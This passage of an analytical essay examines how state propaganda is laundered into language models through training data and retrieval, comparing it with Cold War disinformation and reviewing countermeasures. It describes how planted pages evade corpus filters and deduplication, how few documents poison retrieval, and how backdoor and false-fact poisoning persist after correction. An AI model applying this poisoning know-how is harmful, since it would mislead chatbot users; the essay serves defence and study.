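At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. The filters judge the language and quality of a whole page and did not specifically catch planted comments. Pages with their original comments did not pass much more often, at 7.2 percent. The rates would be different for complete articles, such as those from the Pravda network.

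Deduplication made no difference because it compares whole pages. Two unrelated 1,000-word articles with the same 40-word comment share 36 five-word sequences out of about 2,000, a similarity of 0.02. Deduplication works better against copied articles, but corpus builders often apply it only within each crawl. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora and calculated that removing duplicates across all the crawls would leave 58 million.

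Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. A defence against backdoors may therefore be much less effective against propaganda.

Competing text can weaken the claims that get through. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four small models on statements about 52 well-known facts and varied the share that were false:

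- With 10 percent false statements, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time.
- With 50 percent, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time.
- With 90 or 100 percent, they gave it more than 55 percent of the time.

(The paper's abstract also gives the last figure for the 50 percent level, but its detailed results contradict this.) When true and false statements were equally common, the models still favoured the true ones, probably because they had already learned these facts in pretraining. A model has no such prior knowledge to counter a rumour about an obscure pier, and the new data may also contain few true statements about it.

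### Planted pages in retrieval

Manipulating a model through retrieval takes far less text. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, summarises an experiment in which Zou and colleagues (2025) added documents to a collection that a model searched before answering. Five planted documents per question produced the false answer the researchers had chosen more than 90 percent of the time.

The experimenters wrote each document to match one particular question and put it straight into the collection. A propagandist cannot predict users' exact wording and has to outrank other websites in a search engine. The 90 percent figure therefore shows what happens once planted pages have outranked the others, and is little help in estimating how often they do.

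Li and colleagues tested real propaganda instead of made-up documents. They asked models about territorial disputes and let them retrieve articles from different countries' state media. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model had retrieved, most strongly when the articles were in English and so meant mainly for foreign readers. An ordinary search would usually also return independent reporting, which could reduce the effect.

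### Whether only retraining removes a planted claim

Developers can block a planted page from retrieval, but Graf and colleagues warn that undoing its effect on a trained model "may require retraining models from scratch". Other experiments suggest that developers can correct a model's direct answers without retraining it from scratch, but possibly not everything that depends on those answers.

Further training on clean text does not reliably remove the effects of planted text. It gradually weakened a backdoor that made one of Souly and colleagues' models switch from English to German. But when Tian and Rizoiu gave models further training that left out the countries with false capitals, the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Clean text does little to correct a false answer if it doesn't cover the same subject.

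Training on the correct facts seems to work much better, but direct comparisons can miss lasting damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text in which false statements about capitals replaced true ones, then corrected them. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But when the researchers used the models' answers to choose among the eight cards, the choice was right only 10.8 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Unpoisoned models that received the same correction scored 88.4 percent. Models that had seen the false statements alongside true ones, as is usual on the web, scored 82.7 percent after correction. These results come from small models and a few training runs.

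Churina and colleagues tried a more direct repair. While a poisoned model was answering, they replaced part of its internal activity with that of a clean copy, which restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 percent of cases. This shows that the poisoned model had not entirely lost the ability to answer correctly. However, the repair requires a clean copy, and a developer who had one could use it instead of the poisoned model.

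A developer who knows about a false claim can therefore usually get a model to stop repeating it without retraining it from scratch. Nobody has shown that this also removes the claim's influence on the model's summaries, advice and decisions. Retraining from scratch without the planted text would remove that influence, provided the developer found every copy.

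## How the Cold War and present chains compare

Researchers disagree about how much the Cold War explains about laundering today. Linvill and Warren call Storm-1516 "a return to the past" with better technology. Ward, Pierson and Beyer (2019), in *Formative Battles*, call the present landscape "substantially different in nature", because the internet has multiplied the participants and weakened the news sources that most people once shared. Each view fits part of the evidence, since chains that end with human readers still work much as they did in the 1980s, but chains that end in a language model do not.

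The table compares six chains. In each chain, the first publication is the first hop, and the last hop is the farthest point that researchers have documented. The table leaves out crawlers and search engines.

| | AIDS story (KGB) | Novosti forgery (Britain) | Cartier story (Storm-1516) | Pravda network | Chinese scripted news | Clock Tower X (Israel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First placement | Letter in an Indian daily, 1983 | Forged press release, 1967 | YouTube video, 2023 | Telegram post or Russian news report | Newspaper article from a central script | Website with a disclosure in the footer |
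| Hops | At least 4, to CBS | 1 or 2, to the *Guardian* | 4, to a large X account | 3, to a chatbot | 2 or 3, to a model | 2, to a chatbot |
| Hop that conferred authority | The Segals' study | The Novosti name | African news sites | The chatbot, sometimes a newsroom's link | The newspaper, then the model | The chatbot |
| Time to wide spread | 3 years 8 months | Unclear | 4 days | Few readers; about a year to 40,000 archived pages | Years, through training | Chatbot citations within about 10 months |
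| Cost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $6 million at first, for much besides websites |
| Intended audience | Foreign publics | Readers in the Middle East | Western opponents of aid to Ukraine | Disputed | Chinese newspaper readers | Social media users, search engines and chatbots |
| Evidence of effect | Reports in over 80 countries | Press reports and a Soviet denial | Millions of views | Links and false answers, cause disputed | Changed a small model; commercial models fit the pattern | Citations only |

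The cost row is nearly empty because nobody has published a budget for either campaign. Linvill and Warren infer from the prices of individual parts, such as a video or a website, that laundering has become cheaper, and they are probably right. Ward and colleagues write that the Kremlin spent billions on disinformation in the first three decades of the Cold War, but that total covers every operation. The rows on authority, audience and effect are more useful.

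### Borrowed authority

According to *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017), the KGB "always preferred" to place disinformation in non-Soviet media. Journalists were therefore the people it most needed to deceive, as Thomas Rid points out in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview about an earlier leak from the Social Design Agency. The agency's Doppelgänger campaign instead cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Bild* and the *Washington Post* and signed planted articles with the names of real journalists. It did not have to persuade editors, but it also did not reach the newspapers' audiences, and Rid calls the campaign's own reach "tiny".

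A chatbot can supply the audience that the clones lacked. It answers questions about Ukraine and tax in the same fluent tone, so a user who trusts it on tax may also trust it on Ukraine. The KGB had to find a new journalist or scientist for each story, but a chatbot can repeat a claim from a page that ranks well in a search without anyone agreeing to vouch for it.

Launderers in both periods mixed true material with false to convince readers, as the *Patriot* letter did with its accurate history of germ weapons. True material now also makes a site look normal to search engines and corpus filters. The stolen news on DC Weekly and the unaltered pages planned for the imitation German Wikipedia would serve both purposes.

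Repetition also passes for corroboration in both periods. Ward and colleagues note that when the CIA worked against Guatemala's government in 1954, it planted stories in both the Guatemalan and the international press. A Guatemalan who distrusted the local papers and turned to foreign ones could have found the same message there. A careful reader might still have traced both reports to one source. Pretraining has no step that traces texts to a shared source, so two rewritten versions of one lie count as two texts.

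### Claims of success

Cold War officers overstated how easily they could measure their effect, and some later admitted doing so to get money and promotions. Rid sees the same habit at the Social Design Agency. The agency listed 163 press reports about its work in one spreadsheet, and in some reports to the Kremlin it boasted of this exposure before giving any figures on what it had done. It also took credit for statements by American politicians on such weak evidence that Rid would not accept its claims even as proof of its activity.

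Independent evidence has gaps too. Linvill and Warren cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a US government laboratory. Unlike counts of newspaper articles, the study measured belief. But many Black Americans had other reasons to suspect the government, so nobody can say how much of that belief the KGB caused. Auditors have a similar problem when a chatbot accepts a false claim, because it might have done so without any planted page.

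Researchers can train a small model with and without planted text and compare the results, but historians cannot observe how the 1980s would have gone without the *Patriot* letter. The evidence that planted text can change a small model is therefore stronger than any evidence that the AIDS campaign changed public opinion. There is much weaker evidence that a particular operation has changed a commercial model.

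### Editors and crawlers

During the Cold War, an editor could be bribed, flattered or fooled, but could also refuse to publish a story. The Austrian publication stopped a chain by telephoning the American embassy about a forged document. A crawler saves whatever it can read. When it misses a page, the reason is usually technical, as with the Glassbridge sites that loaded their text through JavaScript. DFRLab concludes that attempts to poison training data vary greatly in their success, "often by chance".

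A developer who filters training data is the closest equivalent to a Cold War editor who refused a story. Bergmanis and colleagues removed Russian state propaganda from the training data for Tilde's European model, and knew of no earlier case of this being done for a language model. Their filter worked on whole websites and groups of documents, whereas an editor could reject one bad story and keep the rest of the paper.

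Language models sometimes refuse instructions, but not reliably. DC Weekly's operators used one to score Fox News stories for importance and rewrite the chosen ones with a political slant. For a story about explosions in Ukraine, the model wrote a neutral article and added a note that it "does not follow the biased preferences mentioned in the initial instructions". The site published both in October 2023. A human editor who objected to the slant could have resigned or warned somebody.

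### Merged sources and varying answers

Every newspaper in a Cold War chain printed a text that an investigator could later compare with the previous version in the chain. A model combines what it learned from many texts and may give no source. Waight and colleagues warn that models can therefore "launder strategic rhetoric into seemingly objective information".

Merging does not always help the propagandist, because it also mixes the claims of rival governments. Li and colleagues tested this in their experiment on territorial disputes. Four models could retrieve state media either from only the country associated with the question's language or from all the countries that claimed the territory. With the mixed sources, every model's answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy. Retrieving propaganda from every side may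 make a model's answers less partisan without making them more accurate.

The answers also depend on who asks. Everyone who watched the CBS Evening News on 30 March 1987 saw the same report, and a historian can still look it up. As the Latvian election study showed, two neighbours who ask a chatbot the same question in Russian and in Latvian can get answers drawn from different sources. No public archive holds those answers, so auditors have to generate their own, which may differ from what users saw.

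Waight and colleagues suggest that a company could hide the differences between answers in different languages by internally translating every question into one language. State-scripted text would still be in the training data, but researchers would lose one of the main signs of it.

### Two shares that are hard to compare

Claims about "flooding" AI training data invite a simple calculation, which divides the 40,000 archived pages from the Pravda network's English site by the roughly two billion pages in a single crawl. (Common Crawl gives 2.14 billion for one July crawl.)

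40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percent

State-coordinated text, by comparison, made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in the CulturaX corpus, a share 820 times as large.

That ratio is misleading because the two shares measure different things. The Pravda figure counts pages on one website, while the Chinese figure counts matching text wherever somebody had copied it. Counting only the Chinese matches on known government or news sites reduces the share to 0.2 percent. The Pravda figure is also a share of pages in every language. If about half of the crawl is in English, the site's share of the English pages is 0.004 percent, and the two corrections together lower the ratio to 50.

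The Pravda figure is also cumulative. The 40,000 pages built up over many crawls, nearly all in the year to November 2025, but they are divided by the number of English pages in one crawl. If the pages were spread evenly over 12 monthly crawls, each crawl contained about 3,300 of them, or 0.00033 percent of its English pages. The Chinese share would then be 600 times the Pravda share. The Chinese share is larger on any of these counts, but how much larger depends heavily on the counting method.

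### The share that matters

A more useful measure is the planted share of the pages on one subject in one language. State-coordinated pages made up as much as 24 percent of the CulturaX pages that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, almost 15 times the average share across the corpus.

If the corpus builders doubled the Chinese part of CulturaX by adding 189 million recipes, the overall share of state text would fall to 0.82 percent. Its share of the text on political subjects would stay the same, because the recipes aren't about politics. Training on the larger corpus would therefore give a model more information about cooking but no new information about Chinese politics.

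The same reasoning applies to the Pravda pages, though DFRLab did not break down its count by subject. A few dozen pages could make up most of the English coverage of an alleged laboratory in Armenia, while all 40,000 would be a small fraction of the pages on the war in Ukraine.

The share of pages that come from state media depends just as much on language. Li and colleagues found that state media of all countries, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. In the multilingual corpus, they supplied 1 percent of Russian pages, 5.3 percent of Arabic pages and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages. Li and colleagues say it would be better to measure state media's share of news pages alone, but they did not count those pages.

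They also compared Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media. Their English sample had 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and the Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements on most topics related to Crimea. In the two countries' own languages, each side supplied about 430,000 statements. The comparison leaves out the BBC, Reuters and every other outlet that covers Crimea in English, so Russia's share of all English coverage is smaller than these figures. But on a subject that only the two governments write about, the same imbalance would give Russia most of the English text.

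### Influence without a launderer

Cull and colleagues overstate the contrast between the more centralised Soviet system and modern Russia, which they describe as a "loose, networked state" in which many people spread disinformation opportunistically. The Soviet AIDS campaign also depended on people whom nobody controlled, including Jakob Segal, who probably reached his theory on his own. But the KGB knew what it wanted the world to believe about AIDS and worked to spread that belief.

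The Cold War comparison fails when nobody intended to influence AI. Chinese officials who scripted newspaper articles laundered them by hiding their origin from readers at home, but they did not plan for the text to end up in American models. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. None of these conditions requires a lie, a hidden sponsor or a wish to influence chatbots.

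A small additional study by Waight and colleagues, covering vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, suggested that public health bodies can influence models too. A health ministry that publishes its schedule in the national language is not laundering information. If "information laundering" covered every publisher whose text affects a model, it would no longer distinguish KGB disinformation from harmless public health information.

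The two kinds of influence also work best with different writing. The KGB needed a story strange enough for newspapers to repeat, such as the claim that a virus was built at an army base, and one appearance on American television was a major success. In pretraining, a text that appears once has little effect, and dull official phrases have more influence because thousands of pages repeat them. Storm-1516's stories about stolen money resemble the KGB's, and a chatbot is most likely to pick them up through retrieval while they are news.

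The analogy may fit state-scripted text better in future. Governments can now learn from Waight and colleagues' work that free, repetitive text in their own language can affect foreign chatbots, and they could start publishing such text for that purpose.

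## Which Cold War countermeasures still work

Researchers disagree about whether governments can reuse the methods that exposed Soviet disinformation. Cull and colleagues reviewed 11 Western countermeasures and suggested a present-day use for most. Walton (2022), in *What's Old Is New Again*, argued that Washington's old methods are "still applicable" in an age of social media. Ward and colleagues found the old methods "largely inapplicable" and feared they would distract governments from developing new ones.

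The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Cull and colleagues concede that debunking has become harder, because Moscow can outsource its fakes and loses little when caught lying. Walton's main recommendation is to teach digital literacy, which would take a generation and which the Active Measures Working Group never attempted. Ward and colleagues object mainly that propagandists no longer have to get past an editor, that companies control the platforms, and that there is too much material for a small team to refute.

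All three works predate ChatGPT. Chatbots weaken the objection about editors, but not the one about volume. A few companies now choose the text their models train on and the pages their chatbots retrieve, so there are gatekeepers again. A researcher who persuades one developer to drop a source can change the answers that millions of people get.

### Tracing copied text

The working group's analysts compared suspect documents with the CIA's database of forgeries. The closest counterpart to that database is the Pravda Dashboard, a collection of the Pravda network's articles that the Finnish company CheckFirst maintains. DFRLab sampled articles from the dashboard and searched for them in Common Crawl, which anyone can search. American officials detected 12 Soviet forgeries in 1983, whereas CheckFirst and DFRLab had collected 3.7 million Pravda articles by April 2025.

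Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles from 136 countries. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model suggested web addresses for each outlet, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then extracted every page at those addresses from the FineWeb corpora, so the dataset shows which state media pages passed the corpora's filters. Anyone can download it.

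Searching by web address misses copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found seven eighths of their matches with Chinese state text. Phrase matching finds those copies as long as the wording is kept. An obvious next step would be to search the corpora for copies of WorldStateMedia's articles.

Rewording or translating a claim makes it harder to trace. Li and colleagues tried to tell Russian from Ukrainian state reporting on Crimea by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each article. One of the two most useful questions was whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. This method can recognise a point of view in any wording, but it can't identify an article's source, because an article by an independent writer who agrees with Moscow would get the same answer. The working group had the same problem when it judged a forgery by its political message.

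Tracing works better now than in the 1980s if the text is public, but it works badly for commercial models because outsiders cannot search their training data. The KGB's files were also closed, and defectors supplied some of the missing information. Cull and colleagues call whistle-blowers "today's defectors" and propose a legal fund and help finding work for them. The Social Design Agency leak supports their case, because a web search could not have shown that the agency listed AI platforms as a target.

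### Marked copies

In 1986 an American official marked a letter before giving it to a Czechoslovak press attaché, and later recognised his marks on a forgery. The modern equivalent is a marker string, a random sequence of characters placed in a text so that its owner can recognise copies. Some makers of AI tests put one in their files to find out whether a model has been trained on the answers. A model that was not trained on a random ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of producing it by chance.

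Investigators could mark text that a launderer copies automatically, although they cannot mark text that someone else writes. The Pravda network copies the official pages of local institutions, among other sources. A town council's website could show the network's software a notice with one reference number and show everyone else a different number. If a chatbot later gave the number shown only to the network, the notice must have passed through the network. A chatbot repeating an ordinary Pravda article would not prove this, because the model might have learned the same text from TASS.

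The method would suit retrieval better than training. Models rarely memorise a page that appears only once in their training data, and in the bushfire experiment a model often changed the number while keeping the false story. The idea is promising, but no published study of state propaganda seems to have used marker strings this way.

### Exposure for readers and developers

The working group published its findings to warn editors and officials. Anyone who exposes a planted story today also has to warn the developers whose chatbots might repeat it. Besides warning people, a published rebuttal gives chatbots a correction they can retrieve.

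Ward and colleagues cite research finding that corrections often failed to change people's beliefs and that public reports of a falsehood sometimes spread it further. Those findings matter less for a chatbot that searches the web, since a rebuttal that ranks well can change its next answer. The evidence for this is mixed. After NewsGuard debunked the Truth Social story, chatbots in a later audit cited no Pravda sites on the subject, but that audit also asked a more neutral question. In Armenia, chatbots still gave wrong answers about musicians criticising the prime minister months after CivilNet debunked the videos.

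The way a rebuttal is written probably matters too. If an article describes an accusation in its first paragraph and refutes it in the fifth, retrieval software may pass the model only the accusation. Putting the correction in the same sentence as the claim is safer, as is publishing it on a free page in the language of the people likely to ask. In the bushfire experiment, a misleading phrase did more harm than a wrong number, which suggests that careful wording also matters in text that may end up in training data.

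A rebuttal can't help until someone has written it. The working group took four years to publish a paper on the AIDS story, while chatbots repeated the accusation against James Talarico within a day.

Exposure can also pressure developers, who have more to lose than the Kremlin does from a reputation for repeating propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes how the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives in three languages. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model did the scoring, which is a reason to doubt Claude's first place, even though disinformation experts checked its work. Claude's role in the scoring does not explain why models from Nvidia and Alibaba also did well while Mistral's did badly, so developers' choices probably matter.

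Bad publicity has not been enough to fix Mistral's chatbot. NewsGuard included it in the March 2025 audit of Pravda claims. According to bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026), a NewsGuard analysis in April 2026 still found it repeating false claims in 50 percent of English answers and 56.6 percent of French ones.

### Sanctions and the chatbots

Cull and colleagues count sanctions among the methods that worked in the Cold War, because the United States threatened them over the AIDS story when Soviet scientists wanted American cooperation on research. The EU has less to withhold from people who run propaganda sites. In 2025 it sanctioned TigerWeb, the firm behind the Pravda network, but the sites were still publishing in 2026.

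The EU also tried to keep RT and Sputnik from reaching Europeans by blocking them soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This has only partly worked. UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds* reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still access most of the sanctioned sites from within Europe.

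Chatbots are another way round the ban. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from sanctioned Russian outlets in June and August 2026. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied headlines, links, summaries and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. OpenAI replied that it would "look more closely" at the findings. The OECD has since listed the case in its AI incident database (*AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media*, 2026).

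The test is good evidence that developers do not enforce the ban, and Meta AI's refusals show that they could. It is not evidence of laundering, because a user who asks for today's RT headlines knows where they come from. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited an RT article through an Azerbaijani site, which is more worrying as a sign of laundering because the user saw a name other than RT's.

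Some readers do reach these outlets through chatbots. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that Insight News Media counted at least 300,000 visits from AI platforms to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 3,300 a day, which is small for services with more than a billion users, but the count excludes people who read the chatbot's answer without clicking a link.

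The law's requirements are also unclear. Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission to explain how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet. Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to investigate OpenAI and to start infringement proceedings against the other companies. Clear rules backed by fines would probably achieve more than further sanctions on the propagandists, because AI companies want to do business in Europe.

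Even full compliance would leave copies on other sites. Channel 24, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports that Insight News Media found more than 500 cases of sites in ten EU countries republishing Russian state media. Zoe Manzi, an analyst at ISD, describes a "strategic playbook" of laundering stories through intermediaries and proxy outlets.

### Exclusion lists

An exclusion list names sites for a chatbot's search software to ignore. DFRLab recommends this remedy for retrieval, and it works immediately. GDI, which compiles such lists and so has an interest in their success, tested one with 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers given without the list, and for one of the 34 matching answers given with it.

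The list did not clearly improve the answers. Claude agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 of the 34 answers without the list and in 13 of the 34 with it. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the result is compatible with anything from a 14-point fall in agreement to a 31-point rise. A useful test would need several hundred answers and a record of what the chatbot read, because Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations.

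Removing the listed sites will probably have only a limited effect, because it doesn't supply good pages to replace them. GDI chose subjects that mainstream outlets barely cover, so the chatbot may still find the same claim on an unlisted site or go along with the wording of the question.

Lists also go out of date. NewsGuard counted about 150 Pravda sites in early 2025. By April 2026 it counted 370, of which 286 were active, according to bb.lv. A developer using the older list could have missed more than half of the active sites. Maristany de las Casas suggests that AI companies maintain a shared list. This would save each company from repeating the work, but it would also spread any mistake to every chatbot at once.

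### Filtering what a model learns

Developers who want to keep propaganda out of a model's parameters have to act before training. The Latvian company Tilde did so for its TildeOpen model, first blocking blacklisted domains and then deleting Russian documents on subjects such as war and geopolitics.

For the second step, Bergmanis and colleagues used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that sorted the documents into 200 groups by the words that tend to occur together. The method doesn't use web addresses, so it can catch a copied RT article on a machine manufacturer's site. Tilde applied it only to Russian text, so a French or German translation of the same article would get through unless its domain was on a blacklist.

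The drawback of Tilde's filter is that it removes a Russian exile's account of the war along with the Kremlin's. It may therefore leave the model with a data void in Russian on the subjects where propaganda is most common. If a chatbot built on the model then searches the web in Russian, it will find the pages that Tilde removed from training.

TildeOpen's deduplication may be a better defence against copied text. For most languages, including Russian, the software compared each paragraph with the text it had already processed and discarded a document if more than half of its paragraphs were mostly repeats. This leaves one copy of a state article but removes many of the others, which matters because repetition helps a model memorise a text. Nobody has to judge which outlets spread propaganda, either. There was too much English text for the team to do this, so they relied on the deduplication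 that the makers of the original datasets had done.

TildeOpen shows that a small company can filter for propaganda, but without a test of the finished model for political bias, it is unclear whether the filter changes the model's answers.

### Who decides what to exclude

Any list depends on somebody's judgement about which outlets to trust, and Li and colleagues' data show how hard that judgement is. State Media Monitor classes RT as state-controlled, along with Al Jazeera and the American agency that runs Voice of America, which it considered independent until 2025. A developer who blocked every outlet with that label would lose all three. Li and colleagues stress that their labels are not judgements of accuracy.

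The list makers have become political targets. The US government banned Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), from travelling to the country. According to GDI, a federal court stayed the policy behind the ban in July 2026. A developer may reasonably worry that one government will punish it for using a list and another for not using it.

Blocking whole outlets also removes accurate reporting. The NewsGuard figures on Mistral and the Pravda network appear in an article on bb.lv, the outlet that the Latvian election study classed as following Kremlin narratives. A chatbot that blocked bb.lv would lose this useful article about Russian propaganda. The losses are greatest in languages with few publishers. State-controlled outlets supply roughly 10 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, so removing them would leave developers with less text to teach a model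 the language.

According to DFRLab, civil society groups in Ukraine name reliable outlets on "White Lists", and the government lists outlets with clear ties to the Kremlin. A chatbot that favoured the outlets on a White List would not need an update each time the Pravda network registered a new domain. But it would overlook honest new outlets, and someone would still have to decide which outlets are reliable.

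Exclusion is easiest to justify for covert fronts, such as the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which have no honest reason to hide who runs them. For outlets that publish under their own names, a label does less harm than exclusion if an outlet is listed by mistake, because the user can still read the source.

### Reliable reporting for data voids

The West rebutted Soviet stories and also supplied news, for example through Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, which hired refugees who knew their listeners' languages and politics. Similar reporting could fill data voids, which exclusion lists cannot do. Alyukov and colleagues traced chatbots' links to Kremlin sites to such gaps in credible information.

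Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes gives some support. When models could retrieve Wikipedia articles, their accuracy rose in seven of eight settings. When they could retrieve state media, it fell in eight of 16 settings and rose in two. The Wikipedia result is partly circular because the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia. The state media result is more informative and suggests that adding pages helps only if they are reliable.

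New reporting will do the most good in languages that a hostile state already publishes in, such as Russian in Latvia, though it will have to compete with that state's propaganda. The need is not always greatest in the smallest languages, as the low rates for Somali in the Swedish election study suggest.

Reporters also cannot publish accurate coverage in advance when the subject of a false story is invented. Lawfare gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed. In such cases, the best a newsroom can do is respond quickly once the false story appears.

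Much reliable reporting is closed to crawlers. Independent publishers began blocking them in large numbers in late 2024, mainly to stop AI companies from using their work without paying. They could make an exception for fact-checks, which bring in little money and do the most good when anyone can copy them.

Governments that pay for reporting should do so openly, because hiding their role would also be information laundering. The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty until the early 1970s, and Britain's Information Research Department hid the source of its mostly accurate material.

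### Disclosure that survives the next hop

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a Cold War tool, has already exposed an attempt to influence chatbots by forcing Clock Tower X to file its contract with Israel. The act works when a contractor has an American business to lose, but the United States cannot enforce it against an agency in Moscow.

Disclosure also has to reach chatbot users, and a chatbot that copies one paragraph from a Clock Tower X website omits the legal notice. Developers could fix this by checking the sites their chatbots cite against the public filings and adding a short label to the answer. Maristany de las Casas recommends labels that give a source's origin and ownership. Chatbots in the Latvian study rarely identified hostile state media as such, so labeling could improve considerably.

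The United States now enforces the Foreign Agents Registration Act less strictly. In a memo of 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Civil enforcement continues, but a contractor who hides a foreign client is now less likely to be prosecuted.

### Washington closes its offices

Bondi's memo also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which Ward and colleagues had compared to the Active Measures Working Group. The State Department's equivalent, the Global Engagement Center, had closed two months earlier, in December 2024. The Japan Times (2025) reports that it closed because Congress did not extend its mandate, and that the department moved its work to a new office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on 16 April 2025.

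Rubio accused it of using public money "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", quoted in The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* notes that Rubio's statement did not explain how the office had silenced anyone. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said its work was as critical as ever.

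In 2026 the State Department released documents that it presented as proof of censorship. *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) disputes that reading. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, because Republicans had also accused her former research group at Stanford of censorship. But the department has the files, so the burden of proof is on it.

The center was also a less impressive successor to the working group than its budget suggests. The working group had no budget, and Ward and colleagues note that by March 2018 the center had spent none of the $120 million set aside for it.

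The State Department has not entirely given up analysing foreign propaganda, and it told Congress that it counters disinformation by promoting free speech, according to Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that states and companies received less federal help before the midterm elections.

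France's VIGINUM, universities and groups such as NewsGuard now do much of the reporting and analysis that the US government once did. They can compare texts and trace websites as well as any government office, but they cannot ask an FBI source inside the KGB who wrote a letter. The working group used such a source to confirm that the Ku Klux Klan threats of 1984 were Soviet.

### What AI developers say they do

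AI companies have taken over part of the government's role, because they can see how propagandists use their products. OpenAI has published reports on such misuse for more than two years. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that these users usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models in one operation. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that OpenAI had banned.

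These reports resemble the working group's papers, and readers likewise have to take parts of them on trust. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records, and the June report concerned American debates about AI, in which OpenAI has a stake. Banning an account stops only one way of producing propaganda and does not affect pages already in a search index or a training corpus.

Companies say less about those pages. After the Demos test of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, Nilsson-Julien asked the five developers for comment. Google and xAI had not replied by publication. OpenAI said it had teams that disrupt covert influence operations. Mistral said it invests continuously in detection and that its finished product, unlike the raw models in the test, checks context before answering. If so, a business that builds its own chatbot on a raw model has to add that check itself.

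A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company has a team working against foreign influence operations, and that Claude presents a range of perspectives when a source may have an agenda. Presenting a range of perspectives is sensible for a real dispute, such as who should govern Crimea, but it only makes an invented story, such as one about human flesh in Ukrainian shops, look like one side of a debate.

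None of these replies named a blocked site or explained how the company filters its training data. The working group could show a journalist the misspelling that exposed a forgery. Developers could allow similar scrutiny by publishing their exclusion lists, although launderers would then know which domains to abandon. Developers could avoid that problem by giving the lists to independent auditors in confidence.
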